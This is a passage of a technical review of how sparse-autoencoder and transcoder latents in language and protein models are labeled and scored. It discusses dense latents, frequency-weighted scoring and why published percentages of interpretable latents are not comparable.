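Tests that also show the judge inactive examples seem to allow a different shortcut, which is to work out what the unit does not respond to. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), people saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that did the opposite, then decided which of two new images belonged with the first group. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the activating images with ones that carried little or no information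 about the unit. People still chose correctly 60% of the time for one model and 54% for another, against 50% for guessing. Measured from the 60% and 54% baselines, the model that had scored lower in the original study scored higher than the other. Intruder detection avoids this shortcut because it shows no inactive examples for reference.

### Coherent latents with wrong labels or no name

Jedryszek and Crook had Claude write labels separately from the intruder test, then checked the labels against protein databases and predicted structures. For all 17 latents that passed the test, the label named the right kind of residue. Sixteen labels also included a testable claim about where in the protein the latent fires, and the checks supported 11 of those claims. In one of the failures, the explainer added a false condition to the label of a coherent, easily named latent. It described the latent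 as active on the amino acid proline "at structural boundaries", but the latent fires on 86.5% of all prolines, wherever they are.

By contrast, another latent has a useful label but fails at a threshold of 0.5. It scored only 0.42 on intruder detection because the judge often failed to identify what the excerpts had in common. Its label describes it as responding to residues that bind zinc. Among the two amino acids that usually bind zinc, binding sites were about six times as common where the latent fired as they were overall.

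The hardest cases are latents with a pattern that people can recognize but not describe. Paulo and Belrose count these as interpretable because their definition requires only that a person can tell activating excerpts from others. Colin and colleagues tested recognition and description separately, using SAE latents from six vision models. Some participants clicked on the part of a new image where they expected a latent to be active, and others described the latent in words. Models whose latents were easier to locate generally had latents that were easier to describe, with a correlation of 0.84, but this compares only six model averages and is weak evidence about individual latents. The paper's examples include latents that people located accurately but described badly.

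Such a latent is only partly useful to a researcher who wants to monitor a model. A person who has studied its exemplars could recognize new cases, but couldn't tell a colleague what to look for or find the latent by searching a list of labels. The latent would pass a label-free test but still count as unlabeled.

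## Latents that are active on a large share of tokens

Most latents are active on a tiny fraction of tokens, and the usual tests rely on this. Several of those tests become unreliable for dense latents, which are active on more than about 10% of tokens. These latents are too few to affect the unlabeled share when each latent counts once, but they can make up a sizable part of the latents active on any given token.

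### Excerpts without the latent are hard to find

Detection needs excerpts in which the latent is never active. If a latent is active on a fraction p of tokens, independently from one token to the next, the probability that an excerpt of L tokens contains no activation is

(1 − p)^L

If a latent's activations were independent across tokens, it would be inactive throughout 97% of 32-token excerpts when active on 0.1% of tokens, but throughout only 0.08% when active on 20%. The 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues used make 312,500 such excerpts. A latent active on 20% of tokens would be inactive in about 250 of them, enough for a test with 100 inactive excerpts. A latent active on 30% of tokens would be inactive in only three or four.

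Real activations often come in clusters, however. Suppose a latent stays active for r tokens at a time on average, and its chance of switching on or off depends only on its current state. It then switches on after an inactive token with probability q = p/((1 − p)r), and the probability of an inactive excerpt is

(1 − p)(1 − q)^(L − 1)

The table gives the share of 32-token excerpts that would be inactive under each assumption.

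| Activation frequency | Independent tokens | Runs of ten tokens on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 72% | 96% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 64% |
| 20% | 0.08% | 36% |
| 50% | about 1 in 4 billion | 2% |

Detection scoring can work for a dense latent if its activations are clustered enough. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) reports that some dense latents in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B fire on long unbroken stretches of text. Others respond to word classes, so they probably switch on and off every few tokens.

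Even when inactive excerpts exist, they may be unusual text. Some of the latents that Sun and colleagues describe fire mainly on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. A 32-token excerpt with none of these would have to be something like a column of numbers or a string of punctuation marks. A scorer could separate such excerpts from ordinary prose using either the correct label or the label "English sentences".

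The SAEBench test has a different problem, because ten of its 14 excerpts are random. If a latent fires independently on 20% of tokens, nearly all of the random excerpts will activate it, and a judge that always answers "active" will score almost perfectly. Intruder detection is also difficult for such a latent, because the intruder has to be an inactive excerpt and these are rare.

Fuzzing avoids the shortage if the wrong marks go on inactive tokens within activating excerpts, as in EleutherAI's 2024 version. This works unless the latent fires in very long runs. If a latent is active on 20% of tokens, in runs that average 50 tokens, about a third of its activating excerpts will be active throughout, leaving no inactive token to mark.

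In simulation scoring, latents that are active more often have an advantage. A scorer that marks 90% of active tokens and 5% of inactive ones as active would have a correlation of 0.12 with a latent active on one token in 1,000, but 0.82 with a latent active on 20% of tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* reports that simulation scores were much lower on random excerpts than on a mix of top-activating and random excerpts. It suggests that random excerpts understate the quality of SAE latents relative to the baselines, which are active more often.

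Simulation still fails if the scorer isn't given the information the latent depends on. Some dense latents track the distance from the beginning of the text. A scorer given only 32 tokens from the middle can't infer their position, so even a perfect label would score badly.

Top exemplars are also less informative for dense latents. A latent active on 20% of tokens fires 2 million times in 10 million tokens, and 40 exemplars of 32 tokens each can contain at most 0.064% of those activations. If a latent fires only 200 times, 40 exemplars contain at least a fifth of its activations. The explainer therefore gets a much narrower sample of a dense latent's behavior, especially if all the exemplars come from the strongest activations.

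### Weighting latents by how often they fire

In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found that fewer than 0.06% of latents were dense in SAEs with 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B. That is fewer than 79 per SAE, even in the SAEs with the most latents active per token. The dense latents tended to be less interpretable than the rest, though their interpretability improved in sparser SAEs.

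The average number of latents active on a token equals the sum of the latents' activation frequencies. If 79 latents each fire on 10% of tokens, they contribute 7.9 active latents per token, about 16% of the total in an SAE that averages 50. The SAEs with the largest number of dense latents probably averaged closer to 100, which would reduce the share to 8%. But 10% is the lowest frequency that counts as dense, and if the 79 latents fired on 20% of tokens on average, the share would be 16% again.

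A frequency-weighted unlabeled share takes this into account. If p_i is the activation frequency of latent i, the weighted share at pass mark t is

U_w(t) = (sum of p_i over latents with s_i < t) / (sum of p_i over all latents)

The weighted unlabeled share is the fraction of all activations that come from unlabeled latents. If all 79 dense latents and a quarter of the others are unlabeled, the ordinary unlabeled share is 25.05%, compared with 25% without the dense latents. If the dense latents also produce 16% of activations, and the other unlabeled latents fire as often as labeled ones, the weighted share is 37%.

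In a 2025 research update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue for weighting interpretability scores by how often each latent is active. Someone who runs a typical text through the model and looks at the active latents would want most of them to be interpretable, and a uniform average doesn't measure that. Their extreme example is an SAE in which N dense latents perfectly reconstruct the N-dimensional activations and each of the other latents detects one specific pair of adjacent tokens. Gemma 2 9B's activations have 3,584 dimensions, so in an SAE with 131,000 latents, only 2.7% would be uninterpretable, even though those latents would do all the reconstruction.

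When latents are sampled uniformly, low scores on dense latents are hard to notice in the average. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a results page for one SAE, gives an average score of 0.83 on SAEBench's test of 1,000 latents. If six of the 1,000 were dense and scored 0.5 instead of 0.83, the average would fall by 0.002, which is half the standard deviation Chanin found between repeated runs of the same test.

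Multiplying the scores from a small uniform sample by frequency doesn't solve this, because a random sample of 1,000 latents from an SAE with 131,000 would miss all 79 dense ones about 55% of the time. A researcher could instead pick latents with probability proportional to their frequency, for example by repeatedly choosing a random activation from a large text sample. The fraction of these latents that fail would estimate the frequency-weighted share.

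Smith and colleagues compared several types of SAE for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. Uniform averages of the scores showed no clear pattern, but weighted averages were lower for nearly all types when more latents were active per token. At every level of SAE sparsity, latents that were active more often also scored lower. The same pattern undermined an early comparison of stable and unstable latents in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*. The two groups showed no difference because both came from the frequently active latents, almost all of which were hard to interpret.

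Weighting can also reverse a ranking. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained transcoders whose latents can only be 0 or 1, to remove weak activations, which are often hard to interpret. For the small model SmolLM2 135M, the binary latents scored at least as well as ordinary ones on fuzzing when every latent counted equally, but often scored lower with weighting.

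The binary transcoders had more latents that fired very often. At one layer, the most frequent latent fired on over half of all tokens, with no visible pattern, while no latent in the ordinary transcoder fired on more than 10%. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information once carried by weak activations moved into these frequent latents.

In a single run with the larger SmolLM2 1.7B, binary latents still scored higher than ordinary latents even with weighting, with weighted F1 scores of 0.80 against 0.66 on fuzzing and 0.70 against 0.67 on detection. However, a scorer that always answered "active" would get an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced test like this one. The test also used excerpts of 256 tokens, and a latent active on half of all tokens would have practically no inactive excerpts of that length, even if its activations came in runs of ten tokens. The scores of the densest latents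 are therefore hard to interpret.

Frequency weighting assumes that every activation matters equally. Quirke and colleagues tested something close to this by sorting a binary transcoder's latents by fuzzing score, dividing them into groups with about the same total number of activations, and removing one group at a time. Nearly all the groups had the same effect on the model's prediction error, but two groups with very high scores had a larger effect. Apart from those two, activations of poorly labeled latents mattered about as much as activations of well-labeled ones.

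### Are dense latents a product of training?

Dense latents might be noise that SAE training produces, or they might represent information that the model uses on many tokens. To test this, Sun and colleagues identified the subspace spanned by the directions of the dense latents in an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, and set the activations in that subspace to zero. They then trained a new SAE on what remained. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of latents that weren't dense.

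The new SAE learned almost no dense latents, while the control SAE still learned many. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. In the original SAEs, the number of dense latents leveled off early in training and did not fall later, so more training is unlikely to remove them.

The experiment shows that dense latents depend on something in the model's activations, but it doesn't show that each dense latent has a meaning. A subspace can be real even if an SAE divides it arbitrarily. As evidence of this, an earlier workshop abstract, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that SAEs trained from different random starting points had nearly the same dense subspace but different dense latents.

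*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* describes a similar case for a single direction, the first principal component, along which activations vary most. In the ten models studied, SAEs used between 38 and 106 latents partly aligned with this direction, and almost none of them recurred in another training run. Latents closely aligned with the direction were rare, but they recurred every time. These latents may not be dense, but the result shows that an SAE can represent a stable direction with latents that change between training runs. Even if a label fails for one of these latents, the direction may still have a simple description.

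Dense latents also tend to come in opposite pairs. Sun and colleagues measured this by comparing latent i with every other latent j:

s_i = max over j ≠ i of [cos(w_i, w_j) × cos(d_i, d_j)]

Here w and d are the encoder and decoder directions. If latent j's directions are both opposite to latent i's, both cosines are −1 and the score is 1. Two identical latents would also score 1, but Sun and colleagues found no such pairs. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern also appeared in GPT-2 and in a different type of SAE.

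A likely reason is that a latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies in both directions. According to the workshop abstract, the two latents in a pair are never active together. Text that activates one can therefore serve as an inactive example for the other. Standard pipelines label each latent separately, but an explainer given examples for both could describe the contrast between them, which could help with labeling.

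### Six classes of dense latents

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into six classes, using an automated test for each. They chose the cutoffs partly for illustration, and a few latents passed more than one test.

| Class | What the latent tracks | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or input | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 or below −0.4 |
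| Context-binding | A main subject of the current text | More than 75% of the changes caused by steering go the intended way |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | More than 20% of the encoder direction lies in the ten weakest output directions |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens start with the same character |
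| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | AUC above 0.75 when predicting activity from word class |
| PCA | The first principal component | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

Latents that track position within a sentence or paragraph are mostly in the first ten layers. Sun and colleagues found them by measuring distance from the last period or line break. One paragraph latent didn't respond when they inserted extra line breaks, so it seems to track real paragraph boundaries instead of formatting.

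Meaningful-word latents, also found in early layers, are the easiest to label. Many of them had an AUC of about 0.8, which equals balanced accuracy for a yes-or-no prediction. The label "nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs" would therefore pass a token-by-token test with a threshold of 0.75 but could easily fail at a slightly higher one. Individual word classes predicted activity less well.

Alphabet latents, like the latent for words about reputation, need labels that describe their effect on the output. One alphabet latent is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most start with R. At layer 25, 114 latents passed the alphabet test, and 21 of them were dense. Those 21 were a fifth of all dense latents in that SAE.

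This implies that the SAE has about 105 dense latents, or 0.6% of its 16,384. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found fewer than 79 in SAEs eight times as large. The models and layers differ, but the number of dense latents may depend little on SAE size. If so, their percentage would fall as SAEs grow.

Nullspace latents are difficult to label because their activating text has no obvious pattern and the tokens they promote are mostly ones that rarely appeared in training. They account for about 40% of the dense latents at layer 25. Sun and colleagues removed the information along some of these latents' directions and measured the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is low when the model is confident. Removing several of them changed the entropy much more than removing random latents did, and one had an especially large effect. The effect shrank when the researchers fixed the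 scale of the normalization step just before the output, so this direction apparently adjusts the model's confidence.

"Raises or lowers the model's confidence" would be a useful label for such a latent, but a scorer couldn't apply it from the text alone. Intervention scoring wouldn't suit the latent either, because it relies on finding words that become more common. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy, and their role is unknown.

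PCA latents are also largely unexplained. A single pair of latents pointing in opposite directions usually represented most of the first principal component, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity did not remove these latents or add many more.

Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense latents. They suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Dense latents also activate together so often that an SAE can combine two related signals in one latent without worsening its reconstructions. For example, latents that track sentences are hard to separate from latents that track paragraphs.

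In April 2025, Anthropic looked at dense latents in a much larger dictionary, a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents, and found plausible descriptions for six of the ten densest. One of these responds to content words, one to commas and another to places where a sentence or clause could end. The researchers had expected such broad latents to split into narrower ones in a dictionary this large. Since these had not split, they thought all ten might have an interpretable role. But ten latents are a small sample, and the researchers did not report scores for their descriptions. They also found no opposite pairs, so that pattern may be specific to SAEs.

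### Latents whose subject changes with the text

Context-binding latents are hard to label because they seem to represent different things in different texts. One pair at layer 12 appears to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one article, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When the text changes subject, activity often switches from one latent in the pair to the other.

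Sun and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash label one of these latents from five examples at a time. Examples from the same text led to specific labels, such as references to the *Beautiful Creatures* book series or the band Greta Van Fleet, while examples from different texts led to vague ones, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts". Standard pipelines draw examples from many texts, so they would normally produce vague labels.

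Specific labels could also be a result of showing the explainer five passages about the same thing. Sun and colleagues therefore tested whether the latents influence what the model writes:

1. They gave Gemma 2 2B at least 400 tokens of a text and collected the phrases in it that activated each latent of a pair.
2. The model continued the text without any change.
3. It continued the text again with a push toward one latent, and once more with a push toward the other.
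4. Gemini judged whether each continuation was closer to the first latent's phrases, closer to the second's, or unclear.

They then counted how often a push that changed the judgment changed it in the intended direction. This should happen about half the time if the pushes had no consistent effect. For several pairs, it happened in more than 75% of cases.

To check whether the latents have a fixed meaning, Sun and colleagues repeated the judgments with phrases from other texts. For the 11 best-performing pairs, the share of cases the judge called unclear rose from 2–5% with phrases from the same text to 53–80% with phrases from other texts.

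We would expect some of this difference for any latent, because a continuation tends to resemble phrases from the text it continues. The directions of the changes are better evidence, because both latents' phrases came from the same text and the push still determined which ones the continuation resembled. Sun and colleagues think the latents may work like registers that hold whichever subject is active, but they can't rule out that each latent has a single abstract meaning that is hard to put into words.

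If the register explanation is right, these latents have no fixed topic for a better explainer to find. The explainer could still describe a latent's function, for instance as "the text is on the first of its two main subjects". To apply this label, a scorer would need a long passage with some of the active stretches already marked. On a standard test with short excerpts from unrelated texts, the latent would remain unlabeled.

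### Should training penalize dense latents?

Low scores are the main argument for removing dense latents. Smith and colleagues point out that a common sparsity penalty does nothing to discourage them. It is proportional to the average number of active latents, so one latent that fires on 20% of tokens costs as much as 200 that each fire on 0.1%. They added a term that grows with the square of the frequency, which gives a penalty of the form

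λ Σ (p_i + p_i²/p₀)

λ sets the strength of the penalty, and p₀ is the frequency at which the second term becomes as large as the first. If p₀ is 10%, the penalty is 0.6λ for the latent that fires on 20% of tokens and about 0.2λ in total for the 200 rare ones.

The new penalty removed most dense latents but made reconstruction slightly worse. It tended to give higher frequency-weighted label scores than the standard penalty, although another type of SAE scored best when few latents were active. Once the number of active latents passed a certain point, scores rose as more became active, and Smith and colleagues could not explain why.

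They were unsure whether the change was an improvement. Dense latents might represent something meaningful that nobody had managed to interpret, or the penalty might only split them into less frequent latents that are just as hard to interpret. Splitting does lower the penalty. Replacing the latent active on 20% of tokens with four active on 5% each halves it from 0.6λ to 0.3λ. If none of the four could be labeled, the ordinary unlabeled share would rise slightly and the weighted share would stay the same. The higher weighted scores are therefore some evidence against pure splitting, but they could also come from tests that work better on less frequent latents.

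A commenter on the post objected that dense latents might form a basis for a dense subspace or a common multidimensional feature. Splitting them could then raise interpretability scores while moving the SAE further from the model's real features. The commenter also found the penalty arbitrary, since the standard penalty at least relates to the description length of the activations. The researchers agreed that such splitting was plausible. They defended using arbitrary training methods as long as the evaluation measures what matters, but the commenter doubted that label scores do.

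DeepMind later used a frequency penalty in its public Gemma Scope 2 release. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, describe it as a secondary penalty aimed at high-frequency latents, and Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that it prevented these latents from forming. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) also treats high-frequency latents as a defect. It attributes them to parts of the activations with unusually large values, and argues that they score lower because the examples that activate them have less in common.

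Sun and colleagues argue against penalties that discourage dense latents and suggest that SAEs should set aside some capacity for dense signals. Their results are good evidence that some dense latents carry information the model uses, such as position and confidence. A penalty that makes the SAE lose this information would improve the scores but make the SAE a worse description of the model. However, Sun and colleagues' retraining experiment removed the dense subspace from the activations, so it doesn't show what an SAE does when the information remains and only the penalty discourages dense latents.

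Researchers could test whether the penalty makes the model easier to describe by training SAEs with and without it on the same activations, then trying to recover known signals, such as the distance from the start of a sentence, from each SAE's latents. The penalty would have helped if a few sparser latents with accurate labels carried the signal in the penalized SAE. If the signal was missing, or spread over many latents that no one could label, a lower unlabeled share would be misleading.

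## Why published percentages of interpretable latents cannot be compared

Published percentages of interpretable latents range from 12% to 100%. Some of this variation reflects real differences between SAEs, but the studies also sampled different latents, used different tests and often measured different quantities.

### Ten published results

Two studies in the table below compare kinds of dictionaries. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs with transcoders, which learn to predict a layer's output from its input. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests SAEs that need fewer parameters.

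| Study | Model and dictionary | Latents sampled | Exemplars and explainer | Scorer and test | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023, human ratings | One-layer model, 4,096 latents | Random; 162 latents and neurons in all | Excerpts from 11 activation levels; one person | Same person, 412 ratings | Above 8 out of 14 | Median 12 |
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023, output test | Same | From the 3,636 left after exclusions | Activating text; Claude | Claude picks promoted tokens from an even mix | None | 74% of answers right |
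| Templeton and colleagues, 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | 100 random | Activating text; Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3 Opus predicts activations on new text | None | Chart |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024 | Gemma 2 9B, 81 SAEs with 131,000 latents | 405, five per SAE | Excerpts from the whole range; five people | Same people answer yes, maybe or no | None | Chart |
| Neuronpedia's SAEBench score | Gemma 2 2B, 16,000 latents | 1,000 that fire at least sometimes | 15, mostly strong; GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini, 14 excerpts | None | 83% of answers right |
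| Tian and colleagues, 2025 | Gemma 2 2B, about 1 million latents | 2,061 left after exclusions | As in SAEBench | As in SAEBench | 0.9 | 65% of latents passed |
| Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025 | Gemma 2 2B, 131,000 latents | About 500 | 40 from the whole range; Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 70B, 50 active and 50 inactive excerpts | None | 80.5% right on fuzzing, 75.8% on detection |
| Paulo and Belrose, 2025 | SmolLM2 135M, four SAEs | 56 | No label | Two people find the intruder among five excerpts | 0.8 | One third of latents passed |
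| Jedryszek and Crook, 2026 | Boltz-1 | 141 with fairly low frequencies | No label | Claude Sonnet 4.6 finds the intruder among five | 0.5 | 12% of latents passed |
| *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026 | Pythia-70M, three SAEs | 75 in all | 15 strongest; Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o | No test of the label | None | 100%, 96% and 84% of latents got a label |

### Three meanings of "percent interpretable"

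A published "percentage of interpretable latents" can mean the share of latents above a pass mark, the average accuracy of a scorer's predictions, or the share of activating excerpts that fit the label according to a judge. Only the first can be subtracted from 100% to get the unlabeled share. In the table, the results of Tian and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose, and Jedryszek and Crook are of this first kind.

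The 74% that Bricken and colleagues report is an average accuracy. Guessing would give 50%, and the average for neurons was 58%. The average would also be 74% if 48% of latents had perfect labels and the other 52% had useless ones. Score names can also mislead. Wang and colleagues call the SAEBench score the judge's "average precision", but their formula gives the judge's accuracy, which also counts correct answers on inactive excerpts.

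In a separate test from the one in the table, Templeton and colleagues checked four latents chosen for their straightforward descriptions. Claude 3 Opus rated individual excerpts, covering roughly 1,000 activations of each latent. A 3 meant that the latent cleanly identified the highlighted text, a 2 that it was only loosely related to that text, and a 0 that it was irrelevant. A share of fitting excerpts calculated from these ratings would depend on whether a 2 counts as a fit and on how many weak activations the sample contains, because weak activations match the descriptions less well. Since the judge sees only activating text, the share doesn't show how often the description also fits text where the latent is inactive.

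The rater in Bricken and colleagues' study scored different activation levels of the same latent separately, so the median score of 12 is for activation levels, not whole latents. The 14 points cover the rater's confidence, how well the activating tokens and promoted tokens fit the description, and how specific the description is. A latent could get 11 points, above the mark of 8, even if none of its promoted tokens fit.

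The highest percentages in the table come from *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, where judges could propose a label of one to three words or answer "no clear concept". These percentages are the share of latents that got a label, whether or not the label was right. If the 75 latents were divided equally among the three SAEs, the 84% is 21 out of 25, with a 95% interval from about 65% to 94%.

A pipeline can also have the explainer rate its own labels. In *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026), the explainer rates its confidence in each label as high, medium or low, based on five strong excerpts, five random ones and the tokens the latent promotes or suppresses. A percentage of high-confidence labels would measure only these self-ratings.

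Other percentages in these papers measure how often the judge agrees with humans. In *C²R*, GPT-5 mini's predictions matched those of human annotators 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between the resulting scores was only 0.74. Each annotator made 450 predictions for 30 latents, so about 12 differed from GPT-5 mini's. If these fell on 12 different latents, 40% of the sample would have a different score, and some of those latents could cross a pass mark.

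### Percentages of different groups of latents

Two percentages based on the same pass mark may still be shares of different sets of latents. Before their analysis, Bricken and colleagues excluded 168 latents that never fired on 100 million examples and 292 that fired on fewer than one in a million. Together these make up 11% of the 4,096 latents, so if all the others had good labels, 89% of the whole dictionary would be labeled. Counting the 292 as failures seems reasonable, since the researchers found almost no interpretable latents in that group.

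Excluding latents that never fire changes the percentage far more in some large SAEs than in others. In the three that Templeton and colleagues trained, about 2%, 35% and 65% of latents never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. If 90% of the remaining latents in each SAE had good labels, the share of all latents with good labels would be about 88%, 59% and 32%.

*SAEVerbalizer* uses a language model to filter latents before testing, and two of its test sets differ in how strict the filter is. A score on either set applies only to the latents that passed that set's filter.

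### An average of 85% in three invented SAEs

Suppose three SAEs have ten latents each, and the scores in each SAE average exactly 0.85.

| SAE | Scores of its ten latents | Average | Unlabeled at 0.8 | Unlabeled at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ten at 0.85 | 0.85 | 0% | 100% |
| B | Seven at 1.00, three at 0.50 | 0.85 | 30% | 30% |
| C | Three at 0.99, seven at 0.79 | 0.85 | 70% | 70% |

SAE A is the best of the three at a pass mark of 0.8 and the worst at 0.9. In general, if the average score is m, no score exceeds 1, and the pass mark t is no higher than m, the average only limits the unlabeled share to

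0 ≤ U(t) < (1 − m)/(1 − t)

For an average of 0.85 and a pass mark of 0.8, the upper limit is 75%.

### Two scores for the same language model

Neuronpedia's 83% and the 75.8% from Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose are both average accuracies on a detection test for SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B. The SAEs differ, but the seven-point gap could come entirely from differences in the mix of test excerpts.

Let s be the share of activating excerpts that the scorer marks as active, and c the share of inactive excerpts that it marks as inactive. If none of SAEBench's ten random excerpts activates the latent, the two scores are

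SAEBench: (4s + 10c)/14

Balanced test: (s + c)/2

With s = 0.59 and c = 0.926, the first formula gives 0.83 and the second gives 0.758. A scorer with these error rates on both tests would therefore produce both published figures. It would miss 41% of activating excerpts, but the SAEBench figure would still be higher because SAEBench gives those excerpts less weight.

The studies differ in other ways too, and the published averages don't show how much each difference contributed.

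| Difference | Neuronpedia, 83% | Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 75.8% | Probable effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of test excerpts | 4 chosen to activate, 10 random | 50 active, 50 inactive | Could explain all of it |
| Strength of the active excerpts | Mostly strong | Even across the range | Widens it; amount cannot be recovered |
| Exemplars | 15, mostly strong | 40, four from each tenth of the range | Cannot be recovered |
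| Explainer and scorer | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 70B | Cannot be recovered |
| Dictionary | 16,000 latents, residual stream | 131,000 latents, MLP output | Cannot be recovered |
| Source of text | The Pile | FineWeb, a web collection | Cannot be recovered |
| Excerpt length | 21 tokens | 32 tokens | Probably small |
| Sampling error | 1,000 latents | About 500 latents | Under one point each, if scores have a standard deviation of 0.14 |

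Some of these effects may cancel, so the 83% is not evidence that the first SAE is easier to label. With s and c for each latent, a reader could at least put both results on the same scale. Accounting for the rest of the gap would require running both SAEs through the same pipeline.

### Comparisons within one pipeline

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose did this for SAEs and transcoders trained on MLP layers. They also introduced a skip transcoder, which adds a direct linear path from the layer's input x to the predicted output:

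f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

TopK keeps the K largest latent activations and sets the rest to zero. Each row of the next table compares an SAE with a skip transcoder that has the same dictionary size and K and went through the same pipeline. Fuzzing and detection scores are average accuracies in percent, and simulation scores are correlations. The SAE's score comes first in each pair.

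| Language model | K | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 74.6, 86.4 | 70.2, 80.9 | 0.28, 0.47 |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 71.8, 86.9 | 67.2, 81.1 | 0.30, 0.42 |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 78.4, 89.5 | 72.7, 83.8 | 0.35, 0.51 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 77.2, 85.7 | 71.7, 79.4 | 0.34, 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 80.5, 84.6 | 75.8, 79.6 | 0.35, 0.44 |

The skip transcoder scores higher in all 15 comparisons. The smallest difference, 3.8 points on detection for Gemma, is about four standard errors if latent scores have a standard deviation of 0.14. Replacing the real layer output with the dictionary's output also raised the language model's prediction error less for the skip transcoder in every row, so its higher scores didn't come with lower accuracy. Activation frequencies were similar for both kinds of dictionary, so frequency is unlikely to explain the difference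 in scores.

This is good evidence that skip transcoder latents are easier to label, at least for Llama 3.1 70B and on tests like these. The absolute scores are less informative, because a different scorer or a harder test could change all of them.

A fixed pipeline can also compare groups of latents within one SAE. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) examines latents that are active on a noun such as "shovel" but not when an adjective precedes it, as in "yellow shovel". These latents scored slightly lower on the SAEBench test than latents that stayed active. The paper calls this weak evidence that current labels describe the first group less well.

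### Rankings that change with the protocol

A higher average score doesn't guarantee a lower unlabeled share. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose found that scores were less spread out for transcoders than for SAEs. The detection averages for Gemma are 79.6% for the skip transcoder and 75.8% for the SAE. If the scores were normally distributed with standard deviations of 8 and 14 points respectively, a pass mark of 70% would leave 12% of the skip transcoder's latents unlabeled and 34% of the SAE's. A pass mark of 90% would reverse the order, leaving 90% of the skip transcoder's latents unlabeled and 84% of the SAE's.

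The choice of test can also reverse a ranking. For the Pythia-160M SAEs, K = 32 scores better than K = 64 on fuzzing and detection but worse on simulation. For the skip transcoders, K = 64 is slightly ahead on fuzzing and detection but behind on simulation. The simulation test used only 50 latents, so these two reversals may be noise. Other reversals have a clearer cause, such as researchers counting rarely firing latents as failures or weighting latents by frequency.

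Even a fixed protocol can test two SAEs differently. SAEBench takes random excerpts of 21 tokens and counts an excerpt as active if the latent exceeds 1% of its strongest observed activation. In the 90 SAEs that Wang and colleagues trained, the average number of active latents per token ranged from about 50 to 820 out of 16,384. If activations were independent across tokens and all exceeded the 1% threshold, a latent of average frequency would be active in 6% of random excerpts in the sparsest SAEs and 66% in the densest. A judge that always answered "inactive" would score about 0.67 in the first case and 0.24 in the second. Clustered activations would reduce this difference. Most latents also fire less often than average, which would reduce it further.

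*Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) reports that two common types of SAE tended to score lower on SAEBench's detection test with 128 active latents per token than with 32, while a new type scored almost the same at both levels. Part of that decline could come from the change in the test's mix of active and inactive excerpts. Comparing the types at 128 active latents avoids most of this problem if the SAEs have the same number of latents.

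Small differences between similar SAEs are the least reliable. Chanin ranked SAEs by many of SAEBench's metrics, which cover much more than labels. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 across 30 metrics when the SAEs had different architectures, and 0.08 across 17 metrics when they were variants of a single type. Chanin concludes that SAEBench ranks SAEs reliably "only when they are obviously different".

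Agreement between two benchmarks is stronger evidence if they were developed independently. *CE-Bench* (2025) subtracts a penalty for less sparse SAEs from its interpretability score and sets the size of that penalty to maximize agreement with existing results. Its agreement with SAEBench therefore results partly from this tuning.

A higher label score also doesn't mean that an SAE is more useful for changing a model's behavior. Wang and colleagues compared each SAE's label score with how well its latents could steer the model toward a concept. The rank correlation was 0.30, which means that, ignoring ties, the SAE with the better label score also steered better in about 65% of pairs. Among the SAEs with about 520 active latents per token, the figure was 39%, though with only 15 SAEs this could be chance.

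### What to report with a percentage

To reuse a percentage, a reader needs to know:

- the language model, the layer and part of the model, the number of latents in the dictionary, and the average number active per token
- how the researchers drew the sample of latents, and how many they excluded for each reason
- the number, length and source of the exemplars, and the rule for choosing them
- the exact explainer and its prompt, how many labels it wrote per latent, and whether the researchers kept the best
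- the exact scorer and its prompt
- how many active and inactive excerpts each latent had in the test, how the researchers chose and marked them, and whether the explainer had already seen any of them
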